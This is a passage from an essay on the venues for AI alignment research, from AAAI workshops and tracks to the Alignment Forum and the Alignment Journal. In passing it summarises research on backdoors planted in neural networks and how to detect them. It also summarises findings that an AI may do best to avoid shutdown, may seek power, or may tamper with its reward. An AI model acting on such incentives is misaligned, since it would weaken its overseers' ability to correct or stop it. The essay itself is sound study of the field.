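| AAAI special track on AI alignment | AAAI 2025 and 2026, with a third due in February 2027 | Hadfield-Menell and others | 66 accepted in 2025; 106 in 2026 | Recurring, and archival |

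The two series with the most editions met at general AI conferences, while the workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have mostly been shorter-lived. The later ones also tend to have narrower subjects, such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its internal parts. Researchers in this area share methods and can judge one another's papers without agreeing about how dangerous AI is, which may help a workshop find reviewers.

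Organisers may move a workshop to another conference because they prefer its city or deadline, so a change of host is not always a sign of trouble. But because the host can change, a researcher who missed one edition cannot assume the next will be at the same conference.

### SafeAI, 2019 to 2023

SafeAI is the easiest series to follow because its organisers published a preface or proceedings for every edition. The first edition was a one-day meeting in Honolulu, and Espinoza and four others edited its papers as the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-organised the meeting, and its news item *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers.

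A team from IBM Research won the best paper prize for a method of detecting backdoors in neural networks. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. The trained network then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign that causes it to misclassify the sign as a speed limit sign. The IBM team examined the network's internal activity on all the training examples with a given label. Ordinary and doctored examples produce different activity even when the network gives them the same label, so they form separate clusters, and a person can inspect the suspicious one. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, so a workshop with light review can publish influential work.

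Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) report in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* that 13 of the 44 submissions (29.5 per cent) became full papers, 11 became posters and one became a talk. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the fifth edition took 17 full papers and 11 posters from 48 submissions. At least two committee members reviewed each paper, and they knew who had written it. In the sessions, a discussant also gave a critical review of the papers before a debate with the audience.

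The series had barely grown in two years, but people were staying involved. Three of the five editors of 2019 were still organising it in 2023. Andreas Theodorou reviewed for the workshop in 2021 and helped to run it in 2023. Fabio Arnez was an additional reviewer in 2021, presented a paper in 2023 and joined the organisers of AISafety in 2024. This is roughly how people join Mullins's networks, on a small scale.

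Alignment was a minority interest at SafeAI. In 2021 it came up mainly in one of the four sessions, on autonomous agents, where David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans discussed impact regularisers. These are meant to stop a robot that wants to cross a room quickly from knocking over a vase that nobody thought to mention. The designer subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward:

R′(s) = R(s) − λ d(s, b)

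Here s is the state of the room, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. The robot still breaks the vase if λ is too small and does nothing if it is too large. The baseline is harder to choose. If it is the state of the room at the start, the robot has a reason to undo changes that people make, such as by putting back food they took out of a cupboard.

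Most other papers dealt with self-driving cars, the verification of neural networks, or attacks that fool image classifiers. In 2023 only two of the 28 titles mentioned learning a reward function, a method many alignment researchers hope to use to convey human goals to a machine. That year's programme included a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment with Stuart Russell, as well as an invited talk on driverless regional trains. SafeAI's organisers wanted to bring together people who worry about present systems and people who worry about future ones, but they seem to have attracted more of the first group.

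There is no sign of a sixth edition of SafeAI. In October 2024 SafeAI's home page, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still showed the deadlines for 2023. All eight organisers of SafeAI 2023 also helped to run AISafety in August 2024. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that it received only 11 submissions and accepted eight. Judging by their titles, none of the eight was about alignment. Interest in AI safety had grown enormously by then, so a more likely explanation than lack of interest is that authors had better places to send their papers, including AAAI itself.

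### Archival publication at AAAI

AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* announced a new track for 2023, the year of the last SafeAI workshop. The track was for work on systems that fail to guarantee safety or cannot cope with uncertainty. AAAI renamed it "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" for 2024, and in 2025 the conference had a special track on AI alignment instead. The alignment track's rule on submission limits still used the old track's abbreviation, which suggests that AAAI's staff adapted the new call from the old one.

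Unlike a workshop, a special track takes submissions through the same system as the main track, and its accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings. Authors cannot move a paper between the alignment track and the main track, so when they submit, they must choose which track's reviewers they want.

The criteria are slightly different too. AAAI (2025) told reviewers for the 2026 meeting to ask whether a paper addressed a problem central to building safe systems aligned with human values, and whether it related its work to the existing literature on alignment. A general machine-learning reviewer may not know that literature, so the second requirement is a small step towards the track having its own standards.

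The chairs of the first alignment track were Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio. In this case, the continuity comes from a person rather than an institution. Hadfield-Menell is the only one of the five who has remained for all three years, and he had already organised the one-off workshop at NeurIPS in 2017 and co-written a paper for SafeAI 2023.

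Some SafeAI authors also moved to the alignment track. Russell, Joar Skalse, Saaduddin Mahmud, Shlomo Zilberstein, Matthias König and Holger Hoos all had papers at SafeAI in 2021 or 2023 and in the alignment track in 2025. SafeAI may have ended partly because its host conference began to offer SafeAI's authors a better option.

The papers from the first track fill a 586-page issue of the proceedings, published in April 2025 (AAAI, 2025). The track had 66 papers that year and 106 the next (AAAI, 2026), a rise of 61 per cent, but the whole conference was growing. Reviewers for the main track had roughly 23,000 papers to assess for the 2026 meeting, nearly twice as many as the year before (AAAI, 2026). Without submission figures for the alignment track, one cannot tell whether it became more popular or more selective.

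### What counts as alignment

Some of the accepted papers are clearly about alignment. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies when an AI system would let a person turn it off. In an earlier version of the game, a system that is unsure what the person wants does best to leave the choice to them, because a decision to switch it off is evidence of what they want. Garber and colleagues let the person and the system see different things, and found that the system sometimes does best to avoid being shut down even when the person is perfectly rational, because it may know something the person does not.

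*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of protecting programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level. Some stopped the known attacks, but all failed against newly trained opponents. The result matters for alignment because it shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses its makers cannot easily remove.

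Other papers have a less obvious connection to AI alignment. The 2026 list includes a benchmark for essays in Chinese, a system for diagnosing melanoma and a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look. The 2025 list includes a study of classroom questions that teachers wrote with AI. Some of the confusion comes from the word "alignment", which in machine learning can also mean matching text to images, or one measurement to another. A few authors may have chosen the track for that reason.

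The titles give a rough idea of the balance of topics. Across the two years, 19 of the 172 titles contain the word "preference", mostly in connection with training models on people's choices between possible answers. Five mention backdoors, the subject of SafeAI's prize-winning paper in 2019. Another five mention scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check, or the closely related problem of weak-to-strong generalisation. AAAI listed superintelligence as one of eight topics in both years, but no title contains the word. A paper can deal with a subject that its title leaves out, but most authors seem to have written about problems they could test on existing models.

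AAAI (2026) revised the list for the 2027 meeting, after keeping it the same for the first two years. The list now has ten topics and 22 keywords, up from 12. Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research have replaced "superintelligence", and the organisers ask what happens to an evaluation when a system recognises that it is being tested. They have also added a criterion that rewards datasets, benchmarks and tools "that the community can build on". These changes follow recent research closely, but they may do little to narrow the track because they also give reviewers more reasons to accept a paper.

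### Alignment papers in the main tracks

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have no alignment track, but their main programmes have included alignment papers for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), published at NeurIPS, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without a written definition of one. People watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

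Machine-learning conferences have also accepted theoretical work on alignment. In 2021, NeurIPS published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in certain kinds of environment, most possible goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which usually includes staying switched on.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, appeared at ICML in 2024 and is the best example of a main-track paper that gave other researchers something to work on. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues studied this by having a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

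performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 per cent, and the large model reaches 78 per cent when trained on the small model's answers, it has recovered 60 per cent of the gap. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 often performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when its supervisor was no better than GPT-2.

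Within about a year, two groups had submitted papers on improving this score to AAAI's alignment track, and one of the groups had another paper accepted for 2026. Weak-to-strong generalisation looks like one of the solvable puzzles that Kuhn expected of a mature field, though three papers are not many. It is also debatable whether a small model supervising a large one is a good stand-in for a person supervising a superhuman system.

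There seems to be no good count of alignment papers in the main tracks. ICLR's submission form groups alignment with fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations, so the total for that category would be a poor measure of alignment work alone. A keyword search would include papers that use "alignment" to mean matching text to images, and would miss successors to the off-switch game that use a different term for the subject. A credible study would need people to read a sample of papers and agree on which ones were about alignment.

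Even without a count, these papers show that alignment researchers get work into machine learning's most selective venues, which answers part of the question raised by the field's history. The accepted work is mostly experimental, or else mathematics with a clear theorem, and it has to make sense to reviewers who may never have read anything else on alignment.

### Meetings by invitation

Some of the most sought-after alignment meetings publish no papers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs a series called the Alignment Workshop. Despite the name, no conference approves it, and FAR.AI decides whom to invite. It has met in New Orleans (December 2023), Vienna (July 2024), Singapore (April 2025) and San Diego (December 2025). Each time, NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR was held in the same city at about the same time, so researchers could attend both on one trip.

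People from universities, AI companies and governments give talks, many of which FAR.AI later posts online, and spend the rest of the time in discussion. The series takes no submissions, so there is nothing to review, and a professor who is curious about alignment can attend without having written about it. This makes the series useful for recruiting senior machine-learning researchers, who are unlikely to send a paper to an unfamiliar workshop.

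An invitation list also concentrates influence. FAR.AI's staff have to guess who is worth inviting, and they may never notice a student with a good idea but no connections. Refereed venues are supposed to be more open, as Peter Karp argued when the founders of ISMB chose refereed papers over invited talks. FAR.AI's researchers use both. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-authored two papers in AAAI's 2025 alignment track and one in the 2026 track. Researchers like him can discuss their work at private meetings and get credit for it in the proceedings, but only the proceedings are open to people without an invitation.

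### Poor filters or useful contact

Alignment researchers who want a journal complain that workshops filter papers badly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to show an employer. They add that journalists and officials prefer peer-reviewed research, so workshop papers are of little use in explaining AI risks to the public.

The complaint that workshop papers earn little credit is hard to dispute, since hiring committees in computer science look for main-track papers. Non-archival workshops leave authors free to publish the work formally later, but this helps only those whose papers suit a conference.

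It is less clear how well these venues filter papers. SafeAI accepted about a third of submissions as full papers, close to NeurIPS's quarter, but the two chose from different pools. AISafety openly invited papers that its host conference had rejected, and offered to look at the earlier reviews. A rejected paper can be sound, and a second committee that reads those reviews has more information than one that starts from scratch. The main difficulty is a lack of submissions. With 11 papers and a programme to fill, as in 2024, organisers can hardly be strict.

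Defenders of workshops point to their speed. The papers in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)* (2022) went from deadline to presentation in Vienna in about nine weeks. Authors who submitted to AAAI's alignment track in August 2026 will hear the decision on 30 November and present in Montréal the following February, six months after the deadline. Posting a preprint is faster than either, so the advantage of a workshop is getting early comments in person.

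The other defence is that workshops keep alignment in contact with the rest of AI. CSER argued in 2019 that regular workshops "embed safety in the wider field". As a co-organiser, CSER had an interest in making this claim, but SafeAI's programmes support it to some extent. They included Russell and Hadfield-Menell alongside engineers from Lockheed Martin, Thales and Siemens, who had long experience of certifying dangerous machines. A separate alignment conference would probably have attracted fewer of these engineers.

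Alignment researchers who present at machine-learning conferences have to accept the hosts' format. AAAI allows seven pages of main content in its alignment track, and reviewers need not read anything beyond that. A new defence against backdoors fits in that space, but there is rarely room to argue from first principles that a whole approach to alignment will fail when the writer expects readers to object at every step.

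## The Alignment Forum as a substitute for a journal

The Alignment Forum has no submission deadlines or page limits, so it can publish arguments too long for the seven pages allowed at AAAI. When the site opened in 2018, its developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could now offer much faster and fuller peer review. In 1991, by contrast, Lawrence Hunter and his colleagues wanted a journal and a conference for bioinformatics.

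### The site it replaced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had already tried a forum for its own line of research. According to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), the site opened to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use. It was for technical discussion of problems in MIRI's research agenda and similar ones. "Agent foundations" is mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, including a reasoner that can modify itself or build its successors. Early posts included "Stable self-improvement as a research problem" and "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives".

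By 2018 the site was awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to get started on. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, which introduced a trial version of the new site that July, adds that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and that researchers with other approaches needed to talk to one another. The developers built the new site on the software of LessWrong, a public discussion site about rationality where people had argued about AI risk for years. Habryka (2018) announced the full launch on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*.

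The developers also wanted to help people enter the field. They launched the site with three series of introductory posts and released about one post a day. By 2021 the Forum's list of frequently asked questions, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, recommended four such series. A reader who came across the list late that year took it literally and started at the top, with MIRI's "Embedded Agency", but found it a confusing introduction. Another complained that the list had nothing on interpretability.

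### How posts get in and how votes rank them

Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where it makes up a small part of the content. Members can post directly on the Forum and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Non-members can post on LessWrong, and a member or administrator may notice their work and promote it. Since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit work directly to the Forum and wait a few days for a decision.

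Readers then vote. A vote's weight depends on the voter's "karma", a running total of the votes that other people have given the voter's own posts and comments. *Vote Strength* lists the weights on LessWrong. An ordinary vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Voters can also cast a strong vote, which counts for 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from someone with 1,000 karma and 16 from someone with 500,000. The score of a post is the weighted sum:

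score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is +1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against, and w is the weight. If a reader with 25,000 karma strongly supports a post and seven newcomers cast ordinary votes against it, the post scores 10 − 7 = 3 points. One user recalls that LessWrong adopted the weights partly to stop large influxes of new users from overwhelming the site and its culture. The Forum keeps a separate karma total, meant to reflect the opinion of technical researchers more closely.

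Journal editors also give some people's opinions more weight when they choose reviewers, but reviewers, unlike Forum voters, have to give reasons. Weighted votes are therefore a reasonable guide to what established users want others to read, but they don't reliably show whether a proof is correct. They also make it harder for newcomers to get attention for arguments that established users dislike.

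### Dates, readers and archives

The Forum dates claims as well as a preprint server does, because each post appears with its date as soon as a member publishes it. Authors can edit their posts later, so the date alone does not show when a particular claim first appeared.

The Forum also spreads work quickly among people who already follow alignment. In a survey of about two dozen people, around half seemed to use it as their main way of communicating research. It reaches academics less well. In the comments on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, one researcher wrote that the large amount of blog-style work on the Forum was as hard to summarise for academics as academic work was for LessWrong's readers. The same researcher had heard academics who work on AI safety describe the Forum and LessWrong as an echo chamber "that no one else reads".

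The Forum's record on preservation is good so far. When the old MIRI site closed, Habryka and his colleagues worked with MIRI to import the site's posts and redirect its links. The developers hoped that the Forum would become "the archive and library of the field". In a later discussion, however, one of its administrators considered renaming the Forum or shutting it down and letting somebody else replace it. Closing it would not delete the posts, which also exist on LessWrong, but the same team runs both sites. A journal's articles are usually safer because they are kept in libraries that the publisher does not control.

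### Comments as peer review

It is harder to say whether the Forum certifies research. Its developers described readers' ratings as a distributed form of peer review. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in almost three years, or nearly two posts a day with four or five comments each. Before the launch, 34 early users' predictions of their own activity added up to about one post and three comments a day.

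Posts average four or five comments, close to the four reviews a paper gets at ICLR, but a comment can be a one-line question, and nobody is obliged to read a post to the end. Popular posts also attract far more comments than others. Two experiments were meant to get readers to do more.

The first began in 2021, when Shimi, Collman and Perret set out in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to review posts in depth and learn what peer review for alignment might look like. One of the posts they chose was Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so Kokotajlo asked what people could build with a trillion times as much computing power as they had in 2020. He was responding to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much more computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system with the knowledge of 2020, and then projected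 when that much would be available.

A reader of Kokotajlo's examples might decide that twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for transformative AI with a probability of about 0.8. Unless the reader has some reason to put nearly all of that probability just below twelve, the probability that six would be enough should be fairly large too. Six orders of magnitude could arrive much sooner than twelve, so the reader should also expect transformative AI sooner.

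*Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* argues that the post matters mainly if people could plausibly obtain all twelve orders of magnitude in a short time. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his post did not assume this and that he did not believe it. He was right that it did not, since the argument works even if nobody ever reaches twelve. Forum readers can see the review and his reply together. At a conference he could have made the same point in his rebuttal, but readers of the published paper might never have known about the misunderstanding.

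### The yearly review

The second experiment used LessWrong's existing annual review, in which users look back each winter at posts from the previous calendar year. They vote on which posts deserve attention, review those posts, and then vote again. The delay lets them see whether anyone used an idea, while a conference reviewer has to guess whether anyone will.

In the review of posts from 2021, the organisers encouraged alignment researchers to take part as a trial of a proper alignment review. *Review AI Alignment posts* reports 88 nominated alignment posts. The early leaders were more varied than a single journal would probably publish. They included a technical report on getting a model to reveal what it knows, a mathematical theory of causality, a fictional account of an AI disaster and a long dialogue between two researchers who disagreed.

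The organiser had put off creating anything more official because alignment was "quite preparadigmatic", which made it hard to agree on standards of quality. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that even this version would work. He thought that much alignment writing was conceptually confused or made claims without arguing for them, and that reviewers could only fix this if they reasoned better than the authors. A commenter pointed out that reviewers who reasoned no better could still catch errors if they made different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted this but still did not expect them to catch many.

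Reviewers judge both whether research is worth doing and whether its details are right. Shah said that academic peer reviewers put most of their effort into the details. He expected alignment reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about what is worth doing instead, because commenters on the Forum and LessWrong did not seem very good at engaging with details and often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the alignment organisation Redwood Research, took a similar view.

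Shah gave people detailed comments, usually on papers, but sent them privately. He estimated that public reviews might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. So some of the field's best reviewing probably happens in private documents, where it helps authors who know the right people but nobody else can see it.

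Another participant suggested publishing something like a journal of the top-voted posts, with short reviews, even of posts the reviewer thought were mistaken. Shah replied that everyone already knew researchers disagreed about the value of one another's work. He thought it would be more useful to mark which technical claims people disputed. This would be easier than agreeing on which research matters, and it would give an outsider some idea of what they could rely on.

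Kokotajlo's post came up in this review too. One reviewer, quoted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, credited him with raising an important question but complained that his examples did not show what capabilities the extra computing power would make possible. One of the organisers, who gave prizes for reviews, agreed that Shimi and his colleagues had not described the post fairly, and noticed that it was getting a disproportionate share of the reviewers' attention. Journal editors prevent this by assigning reviewers to every paper they send out. In the yearly review, volunteers choose what to read, so a dull but important post can easily go without a review.

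### From a post to academic papers

The "logit lens" shows how a post can still become part of the academic literature. A language model such as GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word. In August 2020 a blogger who uses the pseudonym nostalgebraist described on LessWrong what happens if one applies this last step early:

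scores after layer k = W · N(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the list of numbers after layer k, N rescales it, and W is the table the model normally uses only at the end. In GPT-2, a sensible prediction of the next word often appeared in the middle layers, and the later layers refined it. This let researchers track how a model's prediction develops with little computation.

The method had a weakness, because nothing forces the early layers to store information in the form that W expects. It gave poor results on some other models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published a paper on a "tuned lens", which first applies a small correction that a program has learned for each layer:

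scores after layer k = W · N(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

They cited the original post by its author's pseudonym, as many other papers on interpretability have done. Academics were willing to credit a blog post once they could run the method themselves. The most useful criticism came from new experiments more than two years after the post, not from the comments under it. Arguments about how advanced AI might behave are much harder to test this way, so their readers depend more on whatever review the Forum can provide.

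### What academic surveys count

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the field's literature and used software to group similar texts. They found 2,138 posts on the Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv. The literature was growing quickly and had several subfields. A few authors wrote a large share of it. Theoretical work was more common on the Forum, and applied work on arXiv.

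Counting only the papers would have missed about three-quarters of these texts. The comparison overstates the Forum's contribution, because a post may be a few paragraphs and a paper may represent a year's work. It is also four years old, and there seems to be no comparable count since. But the split by subject matters more than the total, because a survey of papers alone would make the field look more experimental than it was.

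Later surveys have had this problem. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers peer-reviewed research and leaves out LessWrong and the Forum, though it acknowledges that they are central platforms for some communities and lists the omission as a limitation. Peer review is a reasonable filter when there are thousands of texts of uneven quality, but it excludes all the work of anyone who publishes only on the Forum.

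University hiring committees probably apply the same filter. Karma may impress an organisation whose staff read the Forum, but members of a physics or philosophy department have no reason to know what it means. Authors who need academic credit have to rewrite their posts as papers. Some planned to do this from the beginning. During the trial in 2018, one user asked for better ways to copy equations because parts of the essays would eventually go into "actual papers".

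### Who gets to be a member

The Forum had between 50 and 100 members when it opened and reported the same range in 2021. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The Forum's membership therefore never included everyone in the field, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member.

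In the early days, administrators relied a good deal on personal knowledge. One of them explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that he had approved three or four people from a pile of old applications before an event. Others could get in by writing comments good enough to be promoted, by attending certain events, or because he recognised their names from good alignment work. One would expect Mullins's clusters to admit people this way, since they still depend on personal ties.

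In 2021 an academic who had applied for membership three times without a reply complained publicly in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. He had co-written a post summarising 70 papers on interpretability but could not answer comments on it because of a software fault. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there. He also feared that other academics would laugh at a safety forum that told them to post on a rationality site first and hope for promotion.

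An administrator apologised and replied at length under the complaint. He described members as more like curators than authors, since any member can promote other people's work, and pointed out that most people with posts on the Forum are not members. When his team planned the site, nearly every researcher they consulted refused to take part in an open forum, because most are so bad. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people kept visiting, a problem the team solved by sharing LessWrong's readers. A queue of submissions would have required moderators the team did not have.

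These are good reasons for having a small group of curators, but they do not explain why applicants heard nothing. The academic's strongest point was that anyone can, in theory, submit a paper to a conference and get an answer. The team opened direct submissions that August, perhaps partly because of the complaint. Members of a learned society can usually also vote out the people who run it. On the Forum, a board with representatives of the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions, and ordinary members do not elect it.

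### Research series on company websites

AI companies have their own informal venues. The best known is Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic has published research on the inner workings of language models since December 2021. It grew out of *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal known for interactive articles about machine learning. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had helped to start *Distill*. The journal's editors suspended it in July 2021 because they were exhausted and had come to think that authors might do better to publish such articles on their own sites.

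Transformer Circuits kept some of *Distill*'s practices. "Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 article on how small networks store more features than they have dimensions, was published with comments and replications from outside researchers whom Anthropic had invited. A replication is a stronger check than most peer reviews, because the reviewer has to get the experiment to work. But the authors chose the commenters, and no editor could have rejected the article if the comments had been negative.

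Anthropic publishes shorter reports on its Alignment Science Blog, which other researchers already treat as part of the literature. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses test questions about realistic situations in which an AI system must choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. A language model wrote 2,671 of these questions based on 53 documents from Anthropic's blog, 33 from Redwood Research's blog, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 24 podcast transcripts and the scenario *AI 2027*. Another 1,503 came from a textbook. The choice of sources shows where the researchers expected to find ideas about what could go wrong, but not that they considered every result on these blogs reliable.

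Companies can publish work on their own sites that requires access to unreleased models. Few academics have that access, so outsiders often cannot repeat the work. The company also decides what to leave out, and it has a commercial interest in how safe its models look. Forum users can criticise a post on the page where it appears, but a reader who finds a mistake on a company's blog usually has to publish the correction elsewhere.

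### Insularity and speed

The Forum's critics argue that alignment researchers have cut themselves off. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost them some of its strengths. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the community formed, identifies four mechanisms that spread its ideas: online community-building (including web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. The founders of the Alignment Journal have also criticized forums.

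*Epistemic Norms* proposes turning the habit of sharing ideas on forums into a formal duty to publish the materials behind a claim, so that outsiders can check it. This would help more with experiments than with an argument that depends on ten earlier posts, because an outsider would still have to read all ten before checking the argument.

Defenders can answer that much of the criticism of alignment research appears on the Forum and LessWrong themselves. Shah's doubts about the field's reasoning are public there, as are the membership complaint and the administrator's reply, whereas few conferences publish their disputes with rejected authors. Readers can also respond within hours, while an author at AAAI waits months for a decision.

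Researchers can also use the Forum for ideas that are not ready for a paper. Its rule of thumb is that a thought is welcome if the author would mention it to a colleague in the lab. This makes the Forum less like a journal than like the letters scientists exchanged before journals existed, except that anyone can read them. Letters work well among people who share a background. An administrator recalled that when the Forum began, nearly everyone in alignment had read the same long series of essays on rationality, but that this was no longer true once the field had grown. By then users were complaining that good posts got lost among poor ones, as one would expect when a field outgrows its informal ways of selecting work.

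## The Alignment Journal and the ILIAD proceedings

Before 2026, alignment researchers had to submit journal articles to journals in other fields. The Alignment Journal is the first attempt to create a journal for alignment research. Its founders tested some of its more unusual features on the proceedings of a 2025 conference.

### Articles in other fields' journals

The philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* published Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" in 2020. Gabriel argued that the technical problem of giving an AI system values is closely connected to the question of which values to choose, and he looked for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. A year later *Synthese*, another philosophy journal, published a paper by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the signal meant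 to measure how well it is doing. They used diagrams of cause and effect to work out when a system has an incentive to do this. In 2022 Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* that a sufficiently advanced system would probably take control of its reward if it could.

So established journals did accept work on alignment, including quite speculative work. But two closely related papers that shared an author appeared in a philosophy journal and an AI magazine, and few people read both publications.

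Vincent Müller and a colleague founded Philosophy of AI, a specialist open-access journal that covers subjects from ethics to theoretical philosophy. It is the official journal of the Society for the Philosophy of AI, so this neighbouring field has both a journal and a society, a pair that alignment has lacked. The editors prefer an analytic approach, so an argument about whether a machine can have goals would fit better there than a theorem about learning.

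The founders of the Alignment Journal complain that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and that their editors often don't know the alignment literature. The founders have an interest in saying so, but a philosophy editor who receives a paper on reward tampering may well struggle to find a reviewer.

*Distill*, the interactive online journal that Chris Olah helped start, was closer to what many alignment researchers wanted. In 2019 it published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed testing some alignment methods on people before AI systems were capable enough to take part. In 2020 it began publishing a series on the inner workings of image-recognition networks.

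The editors who suspended *Distill* in 2021 were volunteers. They enjoyed helping authors improve their articles, but it is awkward to coach an author for months and then judge the result impartially.

The Alignment Journal's founders have drawn some practical lessons from this. They plan to publish articles as web pages, possibly with software that came out of *Distill*, but they don't support interactive diagrams, which they consider not worth the effort. They were also prepared to start with plain PDFs. It is less clear whether they have solved the problem of exhaustion, since they pay reviewers but not editors, and it was *Distill*'s editors who ran out of energy.

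### A trial run at ODYSSEY

ILIAD is an organisation that supports alignment researchers who use applied mathematics, and is also the name of a series of conferences. The 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, had its own proceedings. Its organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and another $200 for an excellent one. They offered one reviewer of each accepted paper a further $100 to write a reviewer abstract, a public summary and assessment for people deciding whether to read the paper.

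The Alignment Journal puts the average cost at about 2.5 reviews of $300 each plus the reviewer abstract:

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

The average of $300 would fit if roughly half the reviews earned the higher rate.

Reviewers were instructed to write the abstract in 150 to 500 words, covering caveats, strengths, weaknesses and earlier work, and to leave out any overall verdict. If part of a paper was weak, they had to describe the fault so that readers could judge it for themselves. Authors could ask for changes but did not have to endorse the text.

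One of the papers, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, shows what this adds. They asked when a very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs for unrelated inputs are also unrelated. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the simple rule that each unit applies to the number it receives. Suppose that a unit receives u for one example and v for another, unrelated one, and that both numbers follow the same bell curve. The average product of the unit's two outputs is then

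E[σ(u)σ(v)] = E[σ(u)] × E[σ(v)] = (E[σ(z)])²

where z is any number drawn from that curve. This is zero only if σ averages to zero. A popular choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its average is about 0.4. It pushes the outputs for all examples in the same direction and makes them correlated. Subtracting 0.4 from every output removes the push.

In their abstract, Dunbar and Aaronson state the result and propose these networks as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of AI interpretability. The anonymous reviewer called the result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. A newcomer could not have learned from the abstract how much of the work was new. In the reviewer's plainer terms, the conjecture is that if a network has some rare and surprising property, such as never giving an all-negative output, there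 should be a short structural explanation for it.

Daniel Herrmann signed his abstract of Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", a paper on when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would avoid modifying itself. Herrmann warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that people hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought Demski's definition of a fair decision problem might be useful well beyond that theory. This is the kind of information that Rohin Shah thought the Alignment Forum should provide, because outsiders can learn from it which parts of a paper other experts would question.

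The founders chose these examples to advertise the idea, so the average reviewer abstract may be worse. There was very little conflict between reviewers and authors over the wording, although the founders had expected it. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but took longer to answer authors after the conference.

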